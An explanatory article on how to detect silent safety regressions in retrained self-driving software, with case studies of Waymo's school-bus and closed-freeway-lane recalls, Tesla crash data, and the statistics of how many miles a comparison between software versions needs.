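# Detecting Silent Performance Regressions in Self-Driving Systems That Keep Learning

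## What it means for a driving system to keep learning, and to get worse

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle with little or no help from a person. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, while Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) needs a person to watch and be ready to take over. Developers continually retrain this software and send new versions to cars already on the road, expecting each version to drive better than the last. It is hard to tell whether a new version is better, because crashes, the clearest evidence, are rare. For example, a new version can be worse at detecting pedestrians on unlit roads and still be replaced a few weeks later without having crashed.

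### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually describe the software as a chain of tasks that the car's computer repeats many times a second. Salako and Muhammad (2026) set out a typical version in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), satellite positioning and motion sensors supply raw data. Perception identifies objects, lanes and traffic lights in the data. Prediction estimates where each road user will go next, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. A safety monitor runs alongside this chain, checks what the main software proposes, and either allows it or intervenes.

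In older systems, each task had its own program, and often several. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes one model for detecting pedestrians, another for tracking cars and another for detecting when a light turned green, an arrangement that became "modular spaghetti" as the system grew.

The end-to-end design replaces much of the chain with one neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters that training adjusts. The network turns sensor data into a path or a steering command. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla replaced its hand-written rules with an end-to-end network for city driving earlier in 2024 and completed the change at the end of that September. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting European approval, describes eight cameras and a network that imitates good human driving.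 The open-source driver-assistance system openpilot made a similar change in 2025. According to *openpilot 0.10*, its developers removed the separate algorithm that computed a feasible trajectory towards the network's predicted path, though one of the system's two driving modes still controls speed by an older method.

Waymo's current design is between the two. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large networks that engineers can train as one piece but that still produce explicit objects and road layouts as steps toward a trajectory, with a separate layer to validate the result. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports the company's warning that its competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that warning because it sells a rival design, but the designs do differ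 in what an engineer can inspect. An engineer can compare a list of objects with what was on the road and count the missing pedestrians, but if the software produces only a path, a pedestrian the network ignored shows up in the output only if the path should have been different.

### Two senses of "keeps learning"

Taken literally, a car that keeps learning would change its own parameters as it drives, so two cars that left the factory identical would differ after a month. Researchers are working on such methods. In *Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive* (2024), Lai, Ohn-Bar and colleagues trained a driving network on a continuous stream of unlabelled video, showing it each image only once. They contrasted this with the usual practice, in which engineers collect data, train, deploy, learn of failures, collect more data and retrain, and then the next version shows new failures.

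Deployed fleets follow the ordinary practice, as Waymo's account of its own cycle shows. A model called the Critic flags poor behaviour in the fleet's driving logs. Waymo then generates better alternatives for the flagged events and trains the driving software, called the Driver, on them. The Critic checks in simulation that the fix worked, and the new version goes out to the cars only after the company's safety framework "confirms the absence of unreasonable risk". In a faster loop that runs entirely in simulation, the Driver improves by trial and error, guided by rewards and penalties. The Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, so a weakness common to all three would be hard for any of them to expose, even though Waymo presents the Critic as the safeguard against a Driver that is "grading its own homework".

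The industry calls this cycle the data flywheel. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Tesla's and Waymo's flywheels, and reports that Tesla's had taken in more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots as well as cars, adds that the developer should evaluate each round on data from conditions never used in training, which matters a good deal for detecting regressions. The developer can also release the new version in stages, which *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls gray release. The developer gives the version to a limited fleet or region, watches the safety measures, widens the release step by step and rolls back if something goes wrong.

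Tesla's documents are less explicit than Waymo's about what stays fixed between updates, but they also describe change in terms of software updates. Tesla says the release of version 13 at the end of 2024 changed where customers used the system, and that software updates have lowered crash rates off the highway.

openpilot shows that the two senses can coexist in one car. Its steering responds with a lag that, according to *openpilot 0.9.9*, varies even between cars of the same model, so the software estimates the lag separately in each car as it drives. The developers first ran this estimator in shadow mode, recording its values without using them, and switched it on in the following release. The driving network, meanwhile, arrives as part of a release and is the same for everyone. What the individual car learns is a calibration, a long way short of learning to drive.

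Vehicle regulators have pushed in the same direction. In 2021, a speaker at the United Nations working party on automated vehicles raised continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to the fleet, as an unresolved issue, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The carmakers' association OICA agreed the next year, in a report on GlobalAutoRegs, that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval needs its own approval before deployment. *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), UN guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, recommends that updates not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. A more recent UN document, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, states as fact that regulated safety systems do not train in the field and that retraining produces a new version that must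 be validated again. The United States does not use the UN approval system, so the developers' own accounts are better evidence for American robotaxis, and these accounts agree with the UN documents.

The learning happens between versions, on the developer's computers. A version (or release) is one fixed set of software and learned parameters running on the fleet. Because each version is fixed, the developer can keep the old one and check for regressions by running it on the same recordings as the new one. But a fault introduced in training reaches every car that installs the update.

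### Performance as a set of failure rates

A car may follow traffic on a motorway almost perfectly and handle roadworks badly, so no single number describes how well it drives. The natural unit for measuring performance is therefore the slice, a defined subset of driving situations. Salako and Muhammad give the example of an urban road, by day, in dry weather, at a junction with traffic lights, with the car moving at 10 to 15 metres per second under software version 5.2. Changing only the speed band makes it a different slice. Here it is more convenient to leave the software version out of the definition, so that the same slice can be compared under two versions.

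The kind of failure also matters within a slice. In a constructed example by Salako and Muhammad, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one slice, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. A monitor with four missed hazards would be far worse, but a log that recorded only "four failures" would look the same for both.

Two weights turn these rates into a statement about harm. Exposure is the amount of driving in which an event could have occurred, in miles or in encounters of a given kind. Severity is how bad the outcome is. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, uses both when it grades hazards, along with controllability. For a given version, the expected harm per million miles is

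H = Σ eₛ × rₛ × cₛ

where the sum runs over all slices, eₛ is the number of encounters of kind s per million miles, rₛ is the probability that the version fails in such an encounter, and cₛ is the severity of the failure. (A slice with two kinds of failure contributes two terms.) The performance of a version is the whole list of rates rₛ, and H is only a summary of it.

A constructed case with two slices shows how much the summary can hide.

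| Slice | Encounters per million miles | Chance of a crash per encounter, old → new | Crashes per million miles, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | 2,000 | 0.0010 → 0.0007 | 2.00 → 1.40 |
| Pedestrian crosses an unlit road | 50 | 0.0010 → 0.0030 | 0.05 → 0.15 |
| Both | 2,050 | | 2.05 → 1.55 |

The new version crashes 24% less often but is three times as dangerous to pedestrians in the dark. The severity weights determine whether it does less harm overall. The update removes 0.6 rear-end crashes per million miles and adds 0.1 pedestrian crashes, so overall harm, H, increases if a pedestrian crash counts for more than six rear-end crashes. With a weight of ten, H rises from 2.5 to 2.9.

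Real fleet data can show the same pattern. Tesla reports airbag-level crashes with its supervised system engaged, or active within the preceding five seconds, for January to October of 2024 and 2025. Its four road classes add up to 106 crashes in 422 million miles in 2024 and 382 in 1,912 million in 2025, so the overall rate fell by about 20%. The rate fell by 40 to 43% on three of the classes but rose by 17% on highways, from 29 crashes in 288 million miles to 142 in 1,206 million. Chance could easily produce a rise of that size (p = 0.44), and the 95% interval runs from a 21% fall to a 75% rise, so the figures neither establish a highway regression nor rule one out. They also measure the software and the supervising driver together, and each year's figures cover several software releases.

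Road class is also a coarse way to divide the data. Tesla notes that its fleet-wide studies do not control for weather, lighting, traffic density or scene complexity. A system could get worse only on unlit streets while its overall urban figure improved by 43%.

### Regressions, and silent ones

A regression is a fall in performance from one version to the next, overall or in one kind of situation. In the notation above, the new version has regressed in slice s if its rₛ is higher than the old version's, and overall if its H is higher with the exposures held fixed. If exposures aren't held fixed, a developer could mistake a change in where people drive for an improvement or a regression in the software. For example, Tesla's customers drove a smaller share of their miles on highways, which have the lowest crash rate per mile, in 2025 than in 2024. The raw totals show a 20% fall in the crash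 rate, but applying the 2025 rates to the 2024 mix of roads gives a fall of about 26%.

The rates in the definition are underlying probabilities, so they don't depend on how many crashes have happened so far. A regression exists as soon as the new version goes into service, even if nobody is ever hurt.

The baseline for judging an update also needs to be chosen carefully. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for updates to driving planners, uses the deployed version as the baseline that no update may fall below. Common measures of forgetting instead use a network's performance just after it has learned a given skill, so they can miss damage already present by then. In one experiment, the deployed planner passed 48 of 56 simulated scenes. After an update that used a technique to protect earlier skills, its average driving score rose from 0.823 to 0.832. The updated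 planner passed three scenes that the old one had failed, but failed one that the old one had passed.

Such a newly failed case is a negative flip. It is weaker evidence than it may look, since the flips in a slice can cancel out and leave the failure rate where it was. But it gives an engineer a specific scene to examine, which an average never does. (The rise in the average was well within the uncertainty of so small a test, and Li and colleagues built their updates from existing driving logs rather than from a live fleet.)

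A regression is silent if its effects are too small or too rare to distinguish from chance in the crash count while the version is in use. Suppose the new version in the constructed example drives 10 million miles before the next update replaces it, which would take a matter of weeks for a fleet that, like Waymo's, covers millions of miles a week. The expected number of pedestrian crashes over that distance rises from 0.5 to 1.5. If crashes occur independently, such counts typically vary by roughly the square root of the expected number, or about 0.7 for the old version. By a common rule of thumb, a difference should be at least twice that to stand out from chance, and one extra crash falls short. The new version has a 22% chance of having no pedestrian crashes. Even two would be weak evidence of a regression, since the old version had a 9% chance of two or more. Meanwhile, the expected total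 number of crashes falls from 20.5 to 15.5, so anyone who watches only the total will conclude that the update was a success.

Whether a regression is silent in this sense depends on how many miles the system drives as much as on the software. Over a billion miles, the same regression would raise the number of pedestrian crashes from 50 to 150, an obvious increase. A silent regression can also leave evidence other than crashes, as when Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses came to light without one.

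Three other things can look like a regression from outside. One is a defect that was always there. Suppose a car cannot recognise a lorry lying on its side, and the fleet first meets one three weeks after an update. The update will appear to have caused the crash. If the previous version fails on the same recording, the defect predates the update and nothing has regressed.

Crashes can also increase because the world changes while the software stays the same. For example, rental scooters might arrive in a city and the car might misjudge their speed. Vehicles that use the same roads without the same software can help show whether an increase came from the software or from its surroundings. Tesla makes this comparison, pointing out that the highway crash rate also rose by 4.6% for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, which would suggest that the rise was not specific to its driving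 system. But the 4.6% figure comes from a statistical model. The raw crash rate for those cars fell slightly, from 0.215 to 0.213 per million miles, so the comparison does less to explain the 17% rise than Tesla suggests.

Some regressions are deliberate trade-offs. Suppose a developer finds that its cars brake hard for drifting plastic bags and that drivers behind then hit the cars. It changes the software to require more certainty before an emergency stop. Rear-end crashes fall, but occasionally a car brakes late for something solid. Performance in that slice has fallen, so this is a regression by the definition, but the developer measured the loss before release and accepted it in exchange for fewer rear-end crashes. If the loss is larger on the road than in the tests, the developer never accepted the excess, which may take just as long to show up in the crash count.

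## A documented regression without a crash: Waymo and stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, after a software update, Waymo's robotaxis began driving past stopped school buses. When an American school bus lets children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side. Other drivers must stop and wait until the bus has finished. Waymo later had to explain the failures to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle defects. Its explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December to recall 3,067 cars.

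### What the August release changed

Waymo's software moves a car when it determines that the car is blocking a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or school bus. Earlier versions did this too, but the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

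An engineer testing either part alone could easily have missed this fault, because it arose from the combination, in which a change to prediction led to a bad planning decision. The priority-vehicle feature had not changed, and the new prediction method may well have forecast traffic better on average, though the filing gives no scores. Waymo responded by changing the order of priorities, so that getting out of the way no longer outranks staying stopped for a school bus. The filing doesn't mention a return to the old prediction method.

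This counts as a regression, rather than a defect that was always there, because Waymo stated that the behaviour "only manifested" with the August release. The company had some reason to prefer that account, since a fault limited to one run of software versions was one it had already fixed by the time it filed. But it was also admitting that an update made the cars worse at something that protects children. The claim could be checked by running the previous version on recordings of the same encounters.

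### Who noticed, and when

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had folded in. According to the filing, the company's field monitoring picked up this event about a week after broad deployment, but engineers only later recognised it as the first of a series. In October, while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with the arm extended, they found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release it as a hotfix, ahead of the normal schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November.

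Waymo's cars therefore drove with the fault for about nine weeks after broad deployment. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the federal investigation, reports that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so it covered up to 18 million miles with the fault. Waymo linked the fault to no collisions and to 12 citations for violations between 25 September and 14 November.

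The lack of collisions is weak evidence of how dangerous the behaviour was. If each of the 12 cited violations had carried a 10% chance of a collision, an unacceptable risk near a school bus, there would still have been a 28% chance of no collisions at all.

WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that an Atlanta television station, WXIA-TV, aired video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus in September. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report about an Atlanta incident. In that incident, the car came out of a side street and stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away along its other side. NHTSA gives the date as 22 September, the same as Waymo's first known event, but the two descriptions differ enough that they may be of separate events. Waymo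 dates its own analysis only to "October", so it is unclear whether its monitoring detected the problem before the television report and the investigation.

Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the earliest evidence, but the city's school district, Austin ISD, went through the footage only after hearing of the Atlanta incident. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district has video of 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. The district's assistant police chief said that bus drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

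The camera programme exists to ticket individual vehicles. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* puts the district's total at a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Nineteen cases among thousands do not stand out until someone sorts the tickets by owner and sees that the same automated driving system committed all of them.

### How much of it was new

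Waymo's cars had probably passed some school buses illegally before the August release. The company's filing with NHTSA refers to "increased rates" of such events, which implies that the earlier rate was above zero. Austin's count starts the day before the release date and nearly four weeks before broad deployment. Education Week (2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025, though all nine could have happened in August or later.

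The regression is only the increase over that baseline, and the public record leaves its size very uncertain. Even if all 12 of the citations that Waymo linked to the fault came from Austin, seven of the district's 19 violations are left over. They may predate the new software or have another cause, or they may never have led to a citation. Taking 15 September as the date of broad deployment, and assuming at least one violation in the first weeks of term, the two extremes look like this:

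| Where the seven other violations fall | 19 August to 14 September | 15 September to 14 November |
|---|---|---|
| All before broad deployment | 7 (1.8 a week) | 12 (1.4 a week) |
| One before, six after | 1 (0.3 a week) | 18 (2.1 a week) |

So Austin's totals could reflect anything from a slight fall to an eightfold rise. If some of the 12 citations came from Atlanta, the range is even wider. The dates of the individual violations would narrow the range considerably, and the district sent Waymo a list of them.

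Austin's school year began one day before the release date, so the cars began encountering far more stopped school buses at almost the same time as the software changed. That increase alone would have raised a rate per mile between July and September, but not a rate per encounter. Waymo did not specify in its filing which kind of rate its engineers saw rising. The case for a regression therefore depends much more on the mechanism Waymo found than on any published count.

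NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 3 December, asks for the missing information: how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, the exact software version at each incident, and how Waymo first learned of the incident. With those answers, an analyst could compute each version's failure rate per encounter and see whether internal monitoring or an outside complaint came first.

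### Violations after the fix

Waymo wrote to Austin ISD on 5 November that software updates were in place. In its reply of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district counted five more violations since Waymo's letter. In one of them, a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. According to FOX 7 Austin, Waymo said its cars "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle". Both descriptions can be true if the student had just left the car's path, but a child who is still in the road can turn back.

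Waymo's assurance was at least premature, but those five violations are weaker evidence against the hotfix than the district thought. The rollout began on 5 November and finished on the 17th. The last of the 19 violations was on the 14th, so some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software.

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had complied, had a fix and would file a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall eight days later. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company declined to suspend service, saying it believed the fixes were sufficient. According to FOX 7 Austin's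 *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*, Waymo also claimed that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. Even if that is true, a comparison with human drivers does not show whether a new version is worse than the old one.

On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a school bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief told reporters, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The rollout could not explain this violation. By late January, the district had counted 23 violations, according to Education Week.

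Still, Austin's figures suggest the fix helped. The district recorded 19 violations in the twelve and a half weeks to 14 November, or 1.5 a week. In the next ten weeks, about seven of which were school weeks, it recorded four, or 0.6 per school week. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, the probability of a drop at least that large would have been about 4%.

The one later violation with a detailed public account had a different cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo car that met a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered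 "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the stop. The event is not evidence that the August fault had survived, because the car stopped and requested help, and the error was the agent's. A simple count of violations would not distinguish it from those of the autumn.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the regulator's document, RQ26006. "A majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. NHTSA kept the total confidential. The document lists eight traffic citations from the Austin district, but the district documented 19 violations, and the two figures have not been reconciled.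 Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

How bad it is that a majority of the incidents came after the fix depends on the period NHTSA counted. The faulty software was in use for under three months. If NHTSA kept counting until the autumn of 2026, the later incidents could outnumber the earlier ones even if the weekly rate had halved. But if the incidents mostly stopped in March, when Waymo says the citations did, most of them must have happened within a few winter months, at a weekly rate not much lower than before the fix. A growing fleet and other causes, such as the agent's mistake in January, could account for part of that rate. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the query as meant to establish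 both what caused the later incidents and whether the remedy was adequate.

### Closed freeway lanes, where no release is to blame

Waymo's other recurring problem of 2026 has a similar outline: violations, a software remedy, then more violations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) sets out the first round. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events, decided on a recall on 8 June and had the new software on every driverless car by the 29th. (Recall 26E026, which Waymo filed in May, is a separate matter. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes.)

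The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department pointed to three cars that entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while officers were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles and still has no final remedy. The company said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving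 Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

None of this shows a regression. In its 2 July filing on the first recall, Waymo says the software failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, but it names no release that introduced either fault. The affected software goes back to March 2022, whereas in the school-bus recall it starts with a single release. That suggests a long-standing weakness, though the wide range of dates may only reflect caution. Published accounts of the November recall do not name a release either.

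Waymo began offering public rides on freeways only in November 2025, so its cars would have met more closures in 2026 even if the software had stayed the same. Counting each incident separately also overstates the evidence, because if seven cars running identical software meet the same row of cones on the same day, their errors are closer to one failure than to seven.

A later update may have undone the June fix before the October incidents, which would be a regression. It is equally possible that the June software never handled this kind of closure and the cars encountered few of them over the summer. Waymo could find out which by running the June version on the recordings from October and November.

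## What crash counts can show about a new version

Suppose a fleet has five crashes with its old software and four with the new version over the same distance. This is only weak evidence that the new version drives better. If the two versions were equally safe, with five crashes expected from each, the new one would still have fewer crashes than the old one 44% of the time.

Fewer crashes show that the new software is better only if four requirements are met. There must be enough crashes to distinguish the difference from chance. The two versions must have driven in similar conditions. Their crash records must be equally complete. Each count must come from one unchanged system, rather than a mix of software and hardware versions. Real releases rarely meet all four requirements, and having too few crashes is often enough to rule out the conclusion.

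### What a clean record rules out

The simplest case is a version that has not crashed at all. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

If a version drives 10 million miles without a crash, its crash rate is below 0.3 per million miles, at 95% confidence. One crash over the same distance would raise that bound to 0.47.

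In *Driving to safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used this reasoning to calculate how far self-driving cars must travel to show that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to travel 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

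Fleets have since grown, and Waymo now reports driving 4 million miles a week. At that pace, its cars would cover 275 million miles in 16 months, but 8.8 billion would still take 42 years. The calculation also assumes a constant crash rate, so to test one version, Waymo would have to leave it unchanged for those 16 months.

Driverless Future, a site that criticises the RAND argument, points out that one crash can kill several people, so the human benchmark should count fatal crashes instead of deaths. This raises the requirement slightly, to 291 million miles. Its larger objection is that testers don't need to wait for deaths, because a car that is good at avoiding minor crashes is probably good at avoiding fatal ones too. The required distance falls quickly for more common events. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger,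 2025) uses a rate of one crash per 30,829 miles for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, counting only crashes for which the driver was mainly responsible. Showing with 95% confidence that a car matches this rate takes 92,355 crash-free miles, again three times the human distance. Waymo's whole fleet now drives that many miles in about four hours.

However, the link between minor and fatal crashes is weaker evidence about an update, because a new version can be worse in one dangerous type of situation without having more minor crashes.

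Waymo's own figures show why a count of zero crashes has to be read alongside the number of miles driven. By June 2026, its driverless cars had been in no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. Waymo lists its crash rate in all three cities as 100% below the human benchmark.

| City | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected at human rates | Chance of none at human rates | Upper bound from zero crashes, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
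|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.004% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 3% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers there. The Atlanta record is almost no evidence of this for Atlanta, since cars no better than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same result. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quoted an earlier company comparison for Atlanta, with no serious crashes against 1.2 expected at human rates. That evidence was even weaker, because cars no better than human drivers would have had a 30% chance of no serious crashes.

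### How many miles a comparison takes

Comparing two versions is harder than comparing one version with a fixed benchmark, because chance affects both counts. The usual model treats crashes as Poisson events, which occur independently and at a constant average rate per mile.

A convenient property of Poisson counts is that the square root of the count has a standard deviation of about ½, however large the count. The difference between two such roots therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.71. Suppose the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (a one-sided 5% test) and wants an 80% chance of catching a real regression (80% power). The true difference between the roots must then be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard deviations, or 1.76. If the old version has λ₀ crashes per million miles and the new one λ₁, the expected difference after n million miles on each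 is √n × (√λ₁ − √λ₀). Setting this equal to 1.76 gives

n = 3.09 / (√λ₁ − √λ₀)²

With a baseline of one crash per million miles, detecting a doubling of the crash rate takes about 18 million miles on each version, and detecting a 20% rise takes about 340 million. The required distance is inversely proportional to the baseline rate, so at Waymo's actual rates it is much longer for the crashes that matter most. The table assumes the whole fleet runs a single version and drives 4 million miles a week.

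| Baseline rate, per million miles | To catch a doubling, on each version | To catch a 20% rise, on each version |
|---|---|---|
| One crash (illustration) | 18 million miles (4.5 weeks) | 340 million (1.6 years) |
| Waymo, any injury: 0.67 | 27 million (7 weeks) | 500 million (2.4 years) |
| Waymo, any airbag deployed: 0.29 | 61 million (15 weeks) | 1.15 billion (5.5 years) |
| Waymo, serious or fatal injury: 0.011 | 1.6 billion (8 years) | 31 billion (about 150 years) |

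If the developer knew the old version's rate exactly, these distances would halve. Using safe miles from earlier versions might reduce them further, but the developer would have to justify the assumptions this requires.

The August 2025 release that led to Waymo's school-bus recall gives a rough idea of how far a real version drives. The fleet drove up to 18 million miles with the fault. Over that distance, the old version would have had about 12 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate, and this test would reliably catch a regression only if the new version's rate were at least 2.3 times the old one. At today's mileage, a version that lasted the same nine weeks would drive 36 million miles, enough to catch a rate about 1.84 times the old one, but the test would usually miss smaller regressions.

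In the earlier constructed example, pedestrian crashes tripled from 0.05 to 0.15 per million miles. Detecting that increase would take about 115 million miles on each version, or 29 weeks.

Tesla's fleet is much larger. At its 2025 mileage and rate of about 0.2 airbag-level crashes per million miles, detecting a doubling in the crash rate would take two weeks, but detecting a 20% rise would still take nine months on each version. The supervising drivers also prevent some of the crashes that would reveal a regression.

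All these distances depend on the Poisson model. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's assumptions: events don't coincide, the expected number is proportional to the distance driven, and one event doesn't make another more likely. A fleet running identical software can violate the last assumption, as when seven Waymo cars entered the same kind of freeway closure on one day. If such clustering doubled the variance of the counts, the required miles would also double.

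### Miles that aren't alike

Waymo's running totals offer a test of whether a lower crash rate means better driving. Its figures to March 2026 imply 156 injury crashes in 220.6 million miles, and its figures to June imply 183 in 271.3 million. The difference is 27 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles from April to June, assuming Waymo did not reclassify earlier crashes in between. The rate fell from 0.71 per million miles in the period to March to 0.53 in the next three months, an apparent improvement of 25%.

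But the cars had also moved to easier streets. Waymo's human benchmark weights local crash rates by where its own cars drive, so it falls when they drive more in places where people seldom crash. For the miles up to March, the benchmark was 3.91 injury crashes per million. For the new miles alone, it works out at about 3.18, or 19% lower. Most of that fall came from the San Francisco Bay Area. Relative to the benchmark, Waymo's rate improved by only about 7%. (A revision to the benchmark between the two editions could also explain part of the fall.)

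Adjusting instead for the mix of cities gives an improvement of 29%. Los Angeles and Atlanta, where Waymo's own injury rate is above its average, made up a larger share of the new miles, so the overall rate would have risen to about 0.75 if the rate in each city had stayed the same. Chance adds more uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the unadjusted change runs from a 50% fall to a 13% rise.

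Exposure depends on when the cars drive as well as where. Crash risk is higher late at night, and Waymo says the overnight share of its cars' miles is about four times the average human driver's, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The company cannot fully correct for this, because the human mileage data it uses are annual averages that aren't broken down by time of day. A version used in the summer also drives in less darkness and rain, and around fewer school buses, than the version that replaces it in the autumn.

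Miles may be the wrong unit. Driverless Future suggests counting junctions instead, since many crashes happen there and an empty straight road tests very little. A developer can also compare failure rates per encounter within a slice, which removes much of the effect of a changing mix, but each slice has far fewer crashes than the total.

### What gets into the count

American crash figures for driverless cars come mostly from reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. Before 16 June 2025, companies had to report crashes with any amount of property damage. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), they now have to report a crash without injuries only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage, unless it involved a single vehicle or the automated car struck something. A crash in which another driver gently bumps a stationary Waymo car may therefore go unreported,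 but one in which a Waymo car gently bumps a stationary car must still be reported.

A change like this can produce a large false improvement, since minor contacts make up much of the raw count. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on 736 crashes of driverless and supervised test vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged 78% too minor for a reasonable person to have called the police. The August 2025 release came two months after the rule change, so comparing its total reported crashes with the spring's would mix the effects of the new rules and the new software. Waymo doesn't expect the rule change to affect its counts of injuries and airbag deployments.

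Those more serious categories have smaller problems. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as causing serious injury, and it marks the case as unknown until it obtains one. If recent crashes are more likely to lack a report, the latest version will look slightly safer than it is. In October 2024, Waymo also began including cases in its injury crashes when the severity was unknown but the case materials mentioned an injury. An analyst comparing totals published before and after that change could mistake the added cases for a regression.

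Even a complete record includes many crashes that better software could not have prevented. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged serious enough to report to the police, the Waymo car was stopped in 28. It was the main contributor in five and possibly in another five. If an update doubled the number of crashes in those last two groups and left the rest unchanged, the total would rise by only 16%. With a baseline of one crash of any kind per million miles, detecting that rise would take about 545 million miles on each version. Counting only crashes in those two groups would reduce the distance to 115 million miles.

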